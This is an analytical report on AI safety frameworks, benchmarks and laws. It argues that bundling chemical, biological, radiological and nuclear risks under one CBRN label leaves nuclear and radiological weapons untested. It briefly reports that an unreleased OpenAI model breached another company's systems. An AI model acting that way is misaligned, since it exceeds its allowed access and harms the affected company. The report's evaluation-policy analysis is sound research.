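Other documents use the label CBRN in a way that makes it easier to overlook the lack of nuclear and radiological tests. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) names CBRN as one of three high-risk domains evaluated. Gupta and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that paper, list the CBRN evaluation in a table as a biology study in which three experts scored answers to 120 prompts. Amazon later ran the broadest radiological and nuclear study of any developer, so the earlier label was probably used out of habit.

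Outside reviewers don't always look for nuclear and radiological tests either. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares testing by eight developers, three of them Chinese, under the heading "Biosecurity & Chemical Risk". It criticises gaps within that heading, such as the lack of chemical evaluations in Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Whether a developer tests for nuclear assistance makes no difference to its assessment under such a heading.

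### The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that anyone can use to compare models. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known one for dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, as a public alternative to AI companies' private tests. Its name suggests that it covers the whole CBRN category. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, each with four possible answers, at a cost of more than $200,000. The benchmark is called a "proxy" because its questions avoid truly dangerous facts and ask about neighbouring or preliminary ones.

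The original version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 412 on chemistry and 2,225 on cybersecurity. The conference version has 3,668 questions in the same three fields. Neither version has a radiological or nuclear section. More than half of the original questions are about cybersecurity, which the standard lists of weapons of mass destruction don't include.

Li and colleagues' introduction mentions the US government's interest in whether AI could help people develop "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, and cyber weapons". They then cover only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, without explaining why they left out radiological and nuclear weapons. One guess is that they lacked the expertise, since the benchmark's writers came from the three fields it covers. Another is that nuclear questions would probably have been harder to get through review, since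 experts removed any question they considered sensitive and lawyers checked the rest against export control rules.

Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker in the benchmark's three fields, but that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. GPT-4 got 82 per cent of the biology questions right, where guessing would give 25 per cent. They also test "unlearning", a way of removing selected knowledge from a model. This cut one small model's biology score from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent. A developer could use the method and announce low scores on a "weapons of mass destruction" benchmark without having targeted the model's knowledge of radioactive sources or nuclear weapons.

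The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) still relies on the chemistry questions for its assessment of chemical weapons, but notes that they measure relevant knowledge, not the ability to develop or use a weapon.

Others have taken the benchmark's name literally. LayerLens' *Benchmark Spotlight* lists nuclear weapons first among the benchmark's topics. LLM Stats' *WMDP*, a page that ranks models by their scores, correctly lists biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but then describes the benchmark as a measure of how far a model could help someone make or use CBRN weapons. xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking tops that ranking with 84 per cent. Someone who trusted the description would take that score as evidence about nuclear and radiological weapons. xAI had not tested the earlier Grok 4 for either.

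## How a single CBRN label shaped developers' capability thresholds

A benchmark with CBRN in its name can mislead people about what researchers measured. In a safety framework, the label also affects what developers must do, because they have promised stronger safeguards, or even a halt, once a model reaches a threshold. If one threshold covers four kinds of weapon, somebody has to decide what counts as reaching it.

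If a bundled CBRN threshold is read literally, a model crosses it by giving enough help in any one of the four fields. A developer that follows this reading has to test all four and act on the worst result. In practice, a company may have good tests in only one field, usually biology, and treat them as a guide to the rest. This produces fewer false alarms but can completely miss a danger in another field.

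### The arithmetic of false alarms and missed dangers

Suppose a developer runs one test for each of the four weapon types, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of flagging a harmless model. If the tests err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent. A developer that tested five harmless models a year would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm that year, compared with 23 per cent if it ran a single such test on each model.

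Real tests wouldn't be fully independent. If the same grading flaw affected all four, they would tend to give wrong results together, and the overall rate would be closer to 5 per cent.

The developer can also bring the overall rate down to 5 per cent by making each test strict enough that its own false-alarm rate is about 1.3 per cent. But if scores are normally distributed, this would cut a test's chance of detecting a dangerous model from 80 to about 60 per cent.

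The next table uses these invented rates to compare three ways of testing. Each figure is the chance that the developer raises an alarm.

| Tests the developer runs | Harmless model | Model dangerous only in biology | Model dangerous only in radiological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology only | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| All four fields | 18.5% | 83% | 83% |
| All four fields, stricter tests | 5% | 61% | 61% |

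A developer that tests only biology will catch the radiological danger 5 per cent of the time, and only because its biology test has given a false positive. It would probably respond by blocking questions about pathogens, which would not reduce the radiological danger.

There is a reasonable case for using biology as a stand-in for the other CBRN fields. If a model's abilities in all four fields rise together and biology reaches the dangerous level first, an alarm in biology gives early warning for the others. But biology did not come first in Amazon's 2026 study, where only the radiological planners gained materially. The warning also helps only if the safeguards it triggers cover the other fields.

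### OpenAI's single category in 2023

OpenAI's first framework set four risk levels for CBRN. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was Medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was High or lower. A model was rated High if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat.

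This definition set no minimum number of victims. A dirty bomb that would kill five people counted as a CBRN threat, just as a contagious virus did. The dirty bomb is also much easier to make for someone who already has a radioactive source. If a single threshold covers all CBRN weapons and has no test of scale, then on a literal reading a model is likely to cross it first by helping with the easiest weapon, which may be one of the least deadly.

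In practice OpenAI didn't apply the threshold that way. Its specialists rated o1 separately for radiological and nuclear weapons in 2024, and its descriptions of the higher levels relied on biological examples. But readers could not have known from the threshold's wording alone how the company would treat a model that was good only at planning dirty bombs.

### The five criteria of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI split its CBRN category. Biological and chemical capability became one of three Tracked Categories, alongside cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological capability became one of the new Research Categories, which cover capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

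The company tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five of its criteria. It gave reasons for moving nuclear and radiological weapons but didn't say which criteria those reasons addressed, so the verdicts in the last two columns are an interpretation of the evidence.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Nuclear weapons | Radiological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable route by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm | Arguable, and easier to show for states than for small groups | Doubtful, since few attacks would be that severe |
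| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Largely fails without classified knowledge | Passes |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches the level of severe harm | Passes | Usually fails |
| Net new | An outcome that the same attacker could not achieve with existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Depends on the attacker | Doubtful |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly put right | Passes | Passes, since contamination has immediate effects |

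Nuclear risk most clearly fails the measurability criterion. OpenAI wrote that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context", and it had made a similar admission about its tests of o1. But this criterion depends on what a developer is able to measure, and the danger is no smaller because a company can't measure it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the change, describes the company's Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". By that description, a field could stay untracked for years only because nobody had built good tests for it.

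The physical barriers OpenAI mentioned, including the need for fissile material and specialised equipment, make a severe outcome less likely, but the plausibility criterion only requires that someone can identify a route to it. For a state that makes its own material, the route is fairly easy to describe: a model helps engineers solve production problems, and the programme finishes sooner.

"Net new" is the hardest criterion to apply. OpenAI acknowledged that basic design information is public, but specialists disagree about whether that is enough for a capable group with the material. If it is, the outcome isn't new and nuclear risk fails the criterion. If the group would also need classified expertise, nuclear risk meets the criterion. A model's help would then be valuable because the expertise is secret, but that secrecy also prevents the company from measuring the help.

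Radiological weapons have nearly the opposite profile from nuclear weapons. A model's help is easier to measure, but an attack would rarely cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Extreme contamination of a major business district might do enough economic damage to qualify. OpenAI's stated reasons barely address any of this. After splitting the CBRN category in two, the company justified moving the nuclear and radiological part by citing fissile material and classified design work, which are obstacles only to nuclear weapons. It said of radiological weapons mainly that its nuclear work "informs" its efforts on them.

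OpenAI still tracks biological and chemical threats as one category, which creates a similar problem. In a footnote, it promises safeguards against both but says it will prioritize biological tests, because biological threats could be more severe, and will use them as indicators for the whole category. In Amazon's study, however, experts judged that the model's instruction matched their own level far more often in chemistry than in biology. This suggests that weak results in biology are poor evidence of weak abilities in chemistry, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI would have missed a dangerous model, since neither field showed material uplift.

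### What the change of status meant

OpenAI measures each major new model against two thresholds, High and Critical, in each Tracked Category. A model reaches High if, for example, it can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and it has promised to halt development until it has specified adequate ones. OpenAI publishes its test results for each category.

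OpenAI has no such levels for nuclear and radiological weapons. It works on threat models and tests, and promises to review the research periodically and share summaries with the public where feasible. It describes the capability broadly, including both meaningful help in creating a radiological threat and help that speeds up the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, without detection. If a model could give such help, the "potential response" would be to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

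OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons of any kind, and it tests whether they do. This basic protection still covers nuclear and radiological weapons, but since moving them to a lower status, OpenAI no longer regularly measures those risks or has a rule about what must happen when the result is bad.

These arrangements may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The immediate cause was cybersecurity, including a breach of another company's systems by an unreleased OpenAI model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds to designate Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI has a separate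 framework for legal compliance but calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

### Anthropic's CBRN-3 and CBRN-4

Anthropic organised its earlier policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two weapons thresholds:

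- CBRN-3 was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. It required the ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against misuse and against theft of the model by attackers other than states.
- CBRN-4 was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams. Anthropic expected this to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet specified.

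If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it. This rule was demanding if "CBRN weapons" was read literally, because doubt about any one of the four types of weapon would be enough to trigger it.

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4. They included classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had applied the safeguards as a precaution when models had clearly approached its thresholds but it wasn't sure they had passed them. In biology, for example, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, partly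 because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

Here the bundled threshold worked as a precaution should, since Anthropic strengthened its protections early without waiting for evidence from all four fields. It is much less clear that those protections covered all four. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for the ASL-3 safeguards concerned CBRN technologies as a whole (Anthropic, 2026). Looking back in 2026, Anthropic called the ASL-3 deployment standard "primarily about" chemical and biological weapons. The category had therefore probably narrowed in practice before Anthropic changed the wording.

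In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the CBRN-3 danger came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a widely shared way around the safeguards was more likely than theft to give them that access. This reasoning makes sense for a weapon whose main obstacle is knowledge, since each extra user might succeed. For a nuclear weapon, the number of users matters much less than whether any of them has fissile material.

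### The thresholds Anthropic has now

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In that version, 3.0, both weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and the last column condenses the wording of version 3.4, the July 2026 edition.

| | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use CBRN weapons | The same kind of help, but only for chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
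| Upper threshold | Substantial help for a moderately resourced state's CBRN programme | Ability to replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon |

Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its threshold and added a test of scale. That test alone would have excluded most dirty bombs but not nuclear weapons, so a wish to concentrate on the largest catastrophes can't explain the whole change.

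Anthropic's announcement gives three reasons for the rewrite, none of them about nuclear or radiological weapons: it was hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could meet the requirements for the higher levels on its own. The policy's changelog calls version 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement. The policy itself comes closest to an explanation in a general remark that the company wants to keep it focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". Anthropic relies on the NNSA to assess its models for nuclear proliferation risks and may have thought a threshold of its own unnecessary, but this is a guess, and it would not account for radiological weapons unless the NNSA's testing also covers them.

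The loss of CBRN-4 matters because the threshold's detailed wording suited nuclear weapons unusually well. Anthropic had added it only in March 2025. It covered expert teams working for a state and counted "substantially accelerating existing processes" as uplift. Such acceleration is the kind of help a commercial model could most plausibly give a nuclear programme that already has engineers and its own source of uranium. Its replacement covers well-funded teams only when they develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

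The new upper threshold names both chemical and biological weapons, but in practice only biological weapons are likely to trigger it. A footnote limits the threshold to weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A contagious disease could do that, but it is hard to imagine a chemical attack that could.

### Google DeepMind's four letters and two levels of harm

Google DeepMind kept the complete category. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which the company published in April, has a single risk domain for help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Within it are two levels, which differ in how much harm an attack could do:

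- A model reaches the Critical Capability Level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift in reference scenarios to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".
- A model reaches the Tracked Capability Level if the uplift creates a material risk of CBRN attacks with "significant but not severe" harm.

Google's tracked level is a lower threshold than its critical level, with a lighter process, and is largely unrelated to OpenAI's similarly named Tracked Categories. Google must develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk before it releases a model that reaches either level. At the critical level, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the release is acceptable, and it recommends stronger protection against theft of the model.

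Google DeepMind added the tracked level in 2026. It had earlier sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest handling (Google DeepMind, 2025). A change like that leaves a gap below the critical level, where most chemical and radiological attacks would probably fall, and the tracked level partly fills it.

This design avoids the main flaw in OpenAI's 2023 wording because a dirty bomb and a pandemic, though still in the same category, lead to different responses.

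But the threshold is narrower than the CBRN label. "Low to medium resourced actors" probably excludes most state nuclear programmes, although a small country's programme might count as medium. Groups with limited resources are also the attackers least likely to obtain fissile material. The wording also doesn't guarantee equally thorough testing in all four fields.

### A model that helps only with radiological weapons

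The table applies the wording of five frameworks to a hypothetical model that materially helps beginners plan a radiological attack but gives no material help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Amazon's researchers found roughly this pattern in an unreleased model in July 2026. Two of the five frameworks are no longer in force.

| Framework | Threshold the model reaches | What follows |
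|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Probably High | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to Medium |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None, though the model fits a Research Category | Possibly stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | CBRN-3, if the help is "significant" | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Nothing that the policy requires |
| Google, April 2026 | Probably the tracked level | Safeguards and a risk review before release |

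Among the current frameworks, only Google's has a threshold that such a model could cross, and whether it did would depend on the scenario. An attack that injured a hundred people would probably count as significant harm, but one that injured two or three might not. To reach the critical level, the model would have to enable a much larger attack than a typical dirty bombing.

OpenAI and Anthropic could still act, since both prohibit using their products to make weapons, and Anthropic says its policy lets it pause work whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. But their own thresholds don't require them to act, and a company with no threshold has less reason to run the expensive human study that would reveal the problem.

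Another case is a model that would save a hostile government's nuclear engineers a year of work. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, it would have been a good candidate for CBRN-4. Today it fits OpenAI's Research Category, which mentions speeding up the development of a nuclear threat. It probably falls outside Google's threshold because of the government's resources. Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for AI that automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large research teams, and it lists "weapons development" among the relevant fields. But the company is evaluating only AI research for now, and saving one programme a year might not count as dramatic acceleration. All three developers use or have used a label that includes nuclear weapons, but none has a current threshold that this model would clearly cross.

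### The objection that attention has narrowed too far

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that AI companies and their advisers have become too attached to one scenario. Rebecca Hersman formerly ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson is a biosecurity specialist. Writing in TIME, they welcome the work on pandemics but object to treating a "lone wolf virus terrorist" as the most serious threat. They make three main points:

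1. A focus on individuals leaves states and organised terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".
2. Tests of pandemic risk are a poor proxy for other threats, because making sarin, an improvised explosive or a disease agent that doesn't spread involves quite different technical steps.
3. Someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological attack later, so a company that ignores smaller threats could miss an early warning of a larger one.

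The wording of the frameworks supports the second point best. OpenAI openly uses biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons, and Anthropic's upper threshold measures scale against a pandemic. The first point fits the lower thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic, which focus on people with little training, and Google's threshold, which is for actors with low to medium resources. It fits less well with OpenAI's Critical level, which includes help for experts, and Anthropic's upper threshold, which assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. Both companies have considered capable groups, though mainly as possible makers of new biological weapons.

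The rehearsal argument is plausible but rests on little evidence. Aum Shinrikyo did switch weapon types, but in the opposite direction, turning to sarin after its attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. This suggests that people who want to cause mass casualties may switch to whatever works, which is a reason to watch for interest in any of these weapons, even if the order is hard to predict.

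Hersman and Nelson ask for "distinct AI safety tests" because the weapons differ, and they also want a broader set of risks covered. Their argument does not really support the bundled threshold. A developer could meet both demands by splitting CBRN into four thresholds and keeping all four. OpenAI and Anthropic instead separated the weapons and then stopped tracking two of them.

Using four separate thresholds with the same invented tests would leave the chance of at least one false alarm at 18.5 per cent, but it would improve the response. A false alarm about radioactive sources would lead to restrictions on those questions without affecting virologists. After a real alarm, the company would also know which specialists to call. Dropping two of the four tests cuts the false-alarm rate to just under 10 per cent, but only because the developer no longer tests for two of the risks.

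Testing all four fields takes money and specialists' time, and a company might reasonably devote most of both to pandemics. Giving dirty bombs an equal share would be hard to defend. But a company can test for dirty-bomb risks less often, or set a higher threshold for them as Google's two levels of harm allow, without dropping the threshold altogether.

Hersman and Nelson suspect that companies have retreated from some of their commitments partly because they lack classified information. That explanation agrees with what OpenAI said about nuclear weapons, but it is much less convincing for the neglect of radiological weapons, since Amazon measured radiological uplift with non-expert volunteers.

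## How AI laws and codes define CBRN risk

OpenAI and Anthropic could drop nuclear and radiological weapons from their thresholds because they had set those thresholds themselves. Meanwhile, lawmakers and regulators were writing rules for the same companies. The European Union's code for advanced AI models, California's law and New York's law all name the four CBRN weapon types, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later rescinded. The rules differ in how much harm must be at stake, how much the model must contribute and what the developer must then do.

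### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models on the European market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to fulfil those duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

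The Code's chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to assess four risks, regardless of what its own analysis finds: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers the risk of enabling "attacks or accidents" involving CBRN "weapons or materials". A model contributes to this risk if, for example, it significantly lowers "barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increases the harm they could do, at any stage from design and acquisition to use.

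The CBRN entry sets no minimum number of deaths. Scale matters only indirectly, because the AI Act defines a systemic risk partly by its significant impact and its ability to spread "at scale", and the Code applies that definition in doubtful cases.

A signatory has to write scenarios for each risk, test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it must first send a report to the EU's AI Office. The report has to compare the model's results with human scores where those exist. OpenAI published no such comparison for the nuclear and radiological questions it gave to o1.

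The signatory must also define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do. The Code generally allows other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four named risks. This works only if companies can measure CBRN risk in tiers, which is difficult for nuclear weapons because so much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The Code partly allows for this difficulty by including "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of test methods and by endorsing precaution where the data are too poor for a complete assessment.

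### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. The AI law database AGORA reproduces the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's central term is "catastrophic risk", which has several parts where CBRN is concerned:

- The risk must be foreseeable and material.
- The model must give "expert-level assistance" to someone who is creating or releasing any of the four CBRN weapon types.
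- The developer's model must "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The risk must not come from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model.

Together, these conditions come close to the idea of uplift, though "expert-level" describes only the quality of the help. Amazon's chemical results showed that instruction can be of expert quality without making a material difference. Requiring a material contribution and excluding public information should prevent some false alarms of that kind.

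The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a higher bar than California's, covering events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Amendments that became law on 27 March 2026, a date given by AI Law Wiki, replaced that definition with California's. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds that a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

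| | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons named | All four, with related materials | All four | All four |
| Minimum harm | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same as California |
| AI contribution | Significantly easier or more harmful attacks | "Expert-level assistance" and a material contribution to the harm | Same as California |
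| Main duties | Test the model, set measurable tiers, release only if the risk is acceptable | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise the assessments | Same as California, with slightly more detail |
| Deadline for reporting a CBRN incident | Not part of the CBRN definition | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The two state laws mainly require disclosure. A large developer must describe how it sets thresholds and applies safeguards, and then do what it described. Neither law requires a separate threshold for each type of weapon or prescribes a particular test. California's legislature gave little reason for naming all four types. Its introductory findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

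### What the wording includes

The differences in wording matter most for nuclear and radiological threats. The nuclear security experts who met AI developers in 2025 were most worried about theft of nuclear material and sabotage of a nuclear site. The EU Code covers theft fairly clearly, since it includes the "acquisition" of materials. The state laws cover the "creation or release" of a weapon, and smuggling plutonium across a border is neither. A court might treat the theft as a first step in creating a weapon, although this isn't written in the laws.

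Sabotage of a nuclear power station raises the question of whether a damaged station counts as a weapon, which held up the radiological weapons treaty in the 1980s. The Code's phrase "attacks or accidents" is easily broad enough to cover such sabotage. The state laws would probably cover it only if a court accepted that the attacker had turned the station into a radiological weapon, or if the model had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which falls under a separate part of the definition.

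A dirty bomb can qualify in either state, but many attacks would cause too few casualties. The laws require more than 50, and the worst real plot in Amazon's study caused 50. An attack could more easily qualify through property damage, because contamination of a business district could cost more than $1 billion even if nobody died.

The exclusion for public information is hardest to apply to nuclear security. It plainly applies when a model repeats a textbook's description of a crude device. But the experts at the 2025 workshops worried about models that combine scattered public records to find a weakness at a site. Although each record is public, the combined analysis may not be available anywhere in a "substantially similar form", in which case the exclusion wouldn't cover it. That seems the better result, because combining the records is the help the attacker needs.

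### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both the California law and the EU Code. It takes its description of CBRN risk almost word for word from the Code, and its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion from California. It leaves out the statute's reference to serious injuries, which matter a good deal for radiological weapons because these may injure many more people than they kill. OpenAI presents the death and dollar figures as one example of severe harm, so it hasn't ruled injuries out.

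The framework then divides CBRN risk into three tiers:

1. The model offers little more than a search engine does, or gives experts minor help.
2. It gives novices enough help to create known biological or chemical threats.
3. It enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or it can be connected to equipment and make a biological threat without human help.

"Novel threat vector" could describe any weapon, but OpenAI's example is a new biological agent. Amazon's unreleased model, which materially helped beginners plan radiological attacks, fits none of the three tiers. It gave too much help for the lowest, and the middle tier doesn't mention radiological weapons.

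OpenAI says it concentrates on biology and chemistry. It explains its lesser focus on nuclear weapons by repeating the reasons in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which are secrecy and the difficulty of getting fissile material, and adds that legal controls on information and equipment make the subject harder to study. It promises more research on nuclear and radiological threats. But it gives no separate reason for having no radiological tier, and a company doesn't need secret weapon designs to test whether a model helps with a dirty bomb.

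The legal definition also lowered the scale of harm from the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths to 50, so it covers smaller attacks, including a very bad dirty bomb. The tiers changed little, and the middle one still describes the same help to novices with biological and chemical threats as the older framework's "High" threshold.

This probably satisfies California law, which only requires OpenAI to explain its approach and follow it. It is less clear whether it satisfies the EU Code. In OpenAI's favour, the Code requires tiers for each identified risk and treats CBRN as one risk, and it allows companies to put more effort into the more serious dangers. But the Code also requires tiers to be "appropriate", which it defines by their purpose, and tiers that don't cover dangerous radiological help are a poor way to assess CBRN risk. The published framework is only a summary of the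 document OpenAI prepares for the EU, so the full version may contain more.

Because the Code groups radiological weapons with chemical, biological and nuclear ones, OpenAI can more easily leave out tiers for them. OpenAI is equally unsure how to measure harmful manipulation, but because the Code lists that risk separately, OpenAI gives it its own section and calls its approach "exploratory". If the Code had also listed radiological weapons separately, OpenAI would have had to write tiers for them or admit just as plainly that it had none.

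### Anthropic's separate documents

In a footnote to its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for harms such as threats to human existence, and handles compliance with legal definitions like California's in separate documents. A dirty bomb that injured 60 people could meet California's definition but would fall far short of Anthropic's.

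Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is its compliance plan for California's AI safety law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a plan, on 19 December 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic says that the framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and includes a system of tiers for evaluating models. It also praises the law for ensuring that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

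Two months later, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds in its voluntary policy and did not specifically explain why. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to the framework that the law requires. Anthropic has designated its compliance framework as that document, so the rule probably doesn't apply to the voluntary policy. The law has therefore kept all four threats within Anthropic's legal obligations, but not within the voluntary policy, which Anthropic describes as its own view of best practice.

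Separate documents are a reasonable response to laws that use different definitions, and they let a company's own policy go further than the law. But a reader who sees only one document can easily get the wrong idea of which weapons the company assesses.

### Explosives and federal policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added explosives to the CBRN list. It warned that the most powerful models might soon pose national security risks in cyberattacks and in the development of "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or explosives (CBRNE) weapons". It assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate models for these risks with agencies that have the relevant expertise.

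The Defense Department added explosives to its own definition in 1998, which later made Strategic Command nominally responsible for large car bombs in Iraq. The Action Plan hasn't repeated that mistake so far, because it is a policy statement that calls for one office to coordinate tests. It doesn't make explosives part of a legal threshold or take responsibility for them away from anyone. Including explosives also makes some sense, since many dirty bomb designs use a conventional explosive, and Hersman and Nelson list improvised explosives among the threats that tests of pandemic risk would miss.

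The trouble would be more likely to return if lawmakers copied the longer list into a definition like California's. A minimum of 50 casualties would not exclude ordinary bombs, since the Oklahoma City truck bomb killed 168 people. Large car bombs also met the test of scale in the Defense Department's 1998 definition. California's exclusion for public information would exclude more, because instructions for many simple explosives have been available for decades. The law would then cover only cases in which a model expertly guided someone through building a very large bomb, and it is hard to object to covering those.

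Developers would still face more false alarms. Miners, demolition firms and chemistry students all have good reasons to ask about explosives. With the hypothetical error rates used earlier, a fifth independent test would raise the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless model from 18.5 to 22.6 per cent. A developer could avoid this by adding an E to "CBRN" without adding a test, but then the label would cover another weapon that nobody had tested for.

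New York's lawmakers kept to the four CBRN weapon types when they amended their law eight months after the Action Plan. The EU Code also lists only those types of weapon among its named risks, but elsewhere it mentions "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities", so a signatory could assess explosives as an additional risk.

Anthropic (2026) has proposed a much shorter list for a federal law. In 2025, it had suggested that Congress require developers to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Its June 2026 proposal lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic says it selected these harms because they are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. The proposal is not entirely consistent, because it also recommends a definition of catastrophic risk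 in line with California's, which names all four weapon types.

The choice of list could also affect state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that President Trump has signed an executive order suggesting several ways to attack state AI laws. Anthropic wants Congress to override state law only if it passes something at least as strong as the proposal. If Congress passed such a law and took over the testing of models for catastrophic risks, but its list covered only biology, state requirements for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons might end.

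### For and against a fixed list

The case for writing the list into law is that it gives every large developer the same minimum. A company can't ignore a weapon because it considers it a low priority, and regulators can compare its answers with its competitors'. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the obligation to consider specific risks as an advance on what companies did before. The Georgetown research centre CSET suggests that the Code may influence what other countries expect.

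Anthropic's two documents are some evidence for this view. The company changed its voluntary policy five times between February and July 2026, while the California definition stayed the same. Amazon's result also supports keeping radiological weapons on a list. Most people in AI safety had ranked them near the bottom, and a legislature relying on that ranking in 2025 might well have left them out.

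One argument against listing the four types of weapon in law is that the list can stay in force after the evidence no longer supports it. Suppose several good studies found that models gave no meaningful help with one of the four, and that the main obstacle was material no model could supply. Developers would still have to address that weapon in their frameworks, and specialists would spend time on it that they could have spent on pandemics. It is just as possible that a threat missing from the list would get too little attention when it became serious.

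Under the state laws, an outdated entry places a fairly small burden on developers, since they can deal with a minor risk in a few paragraphs. For the same reason, the laws do little to ensure that anyone tests for that risk. OpenAI has a legal framework that names radiological weapons but has no tier for them. The EU Code is stricter, so an outdated entry would be more of a burden there, and a missing test would be harder to defend.

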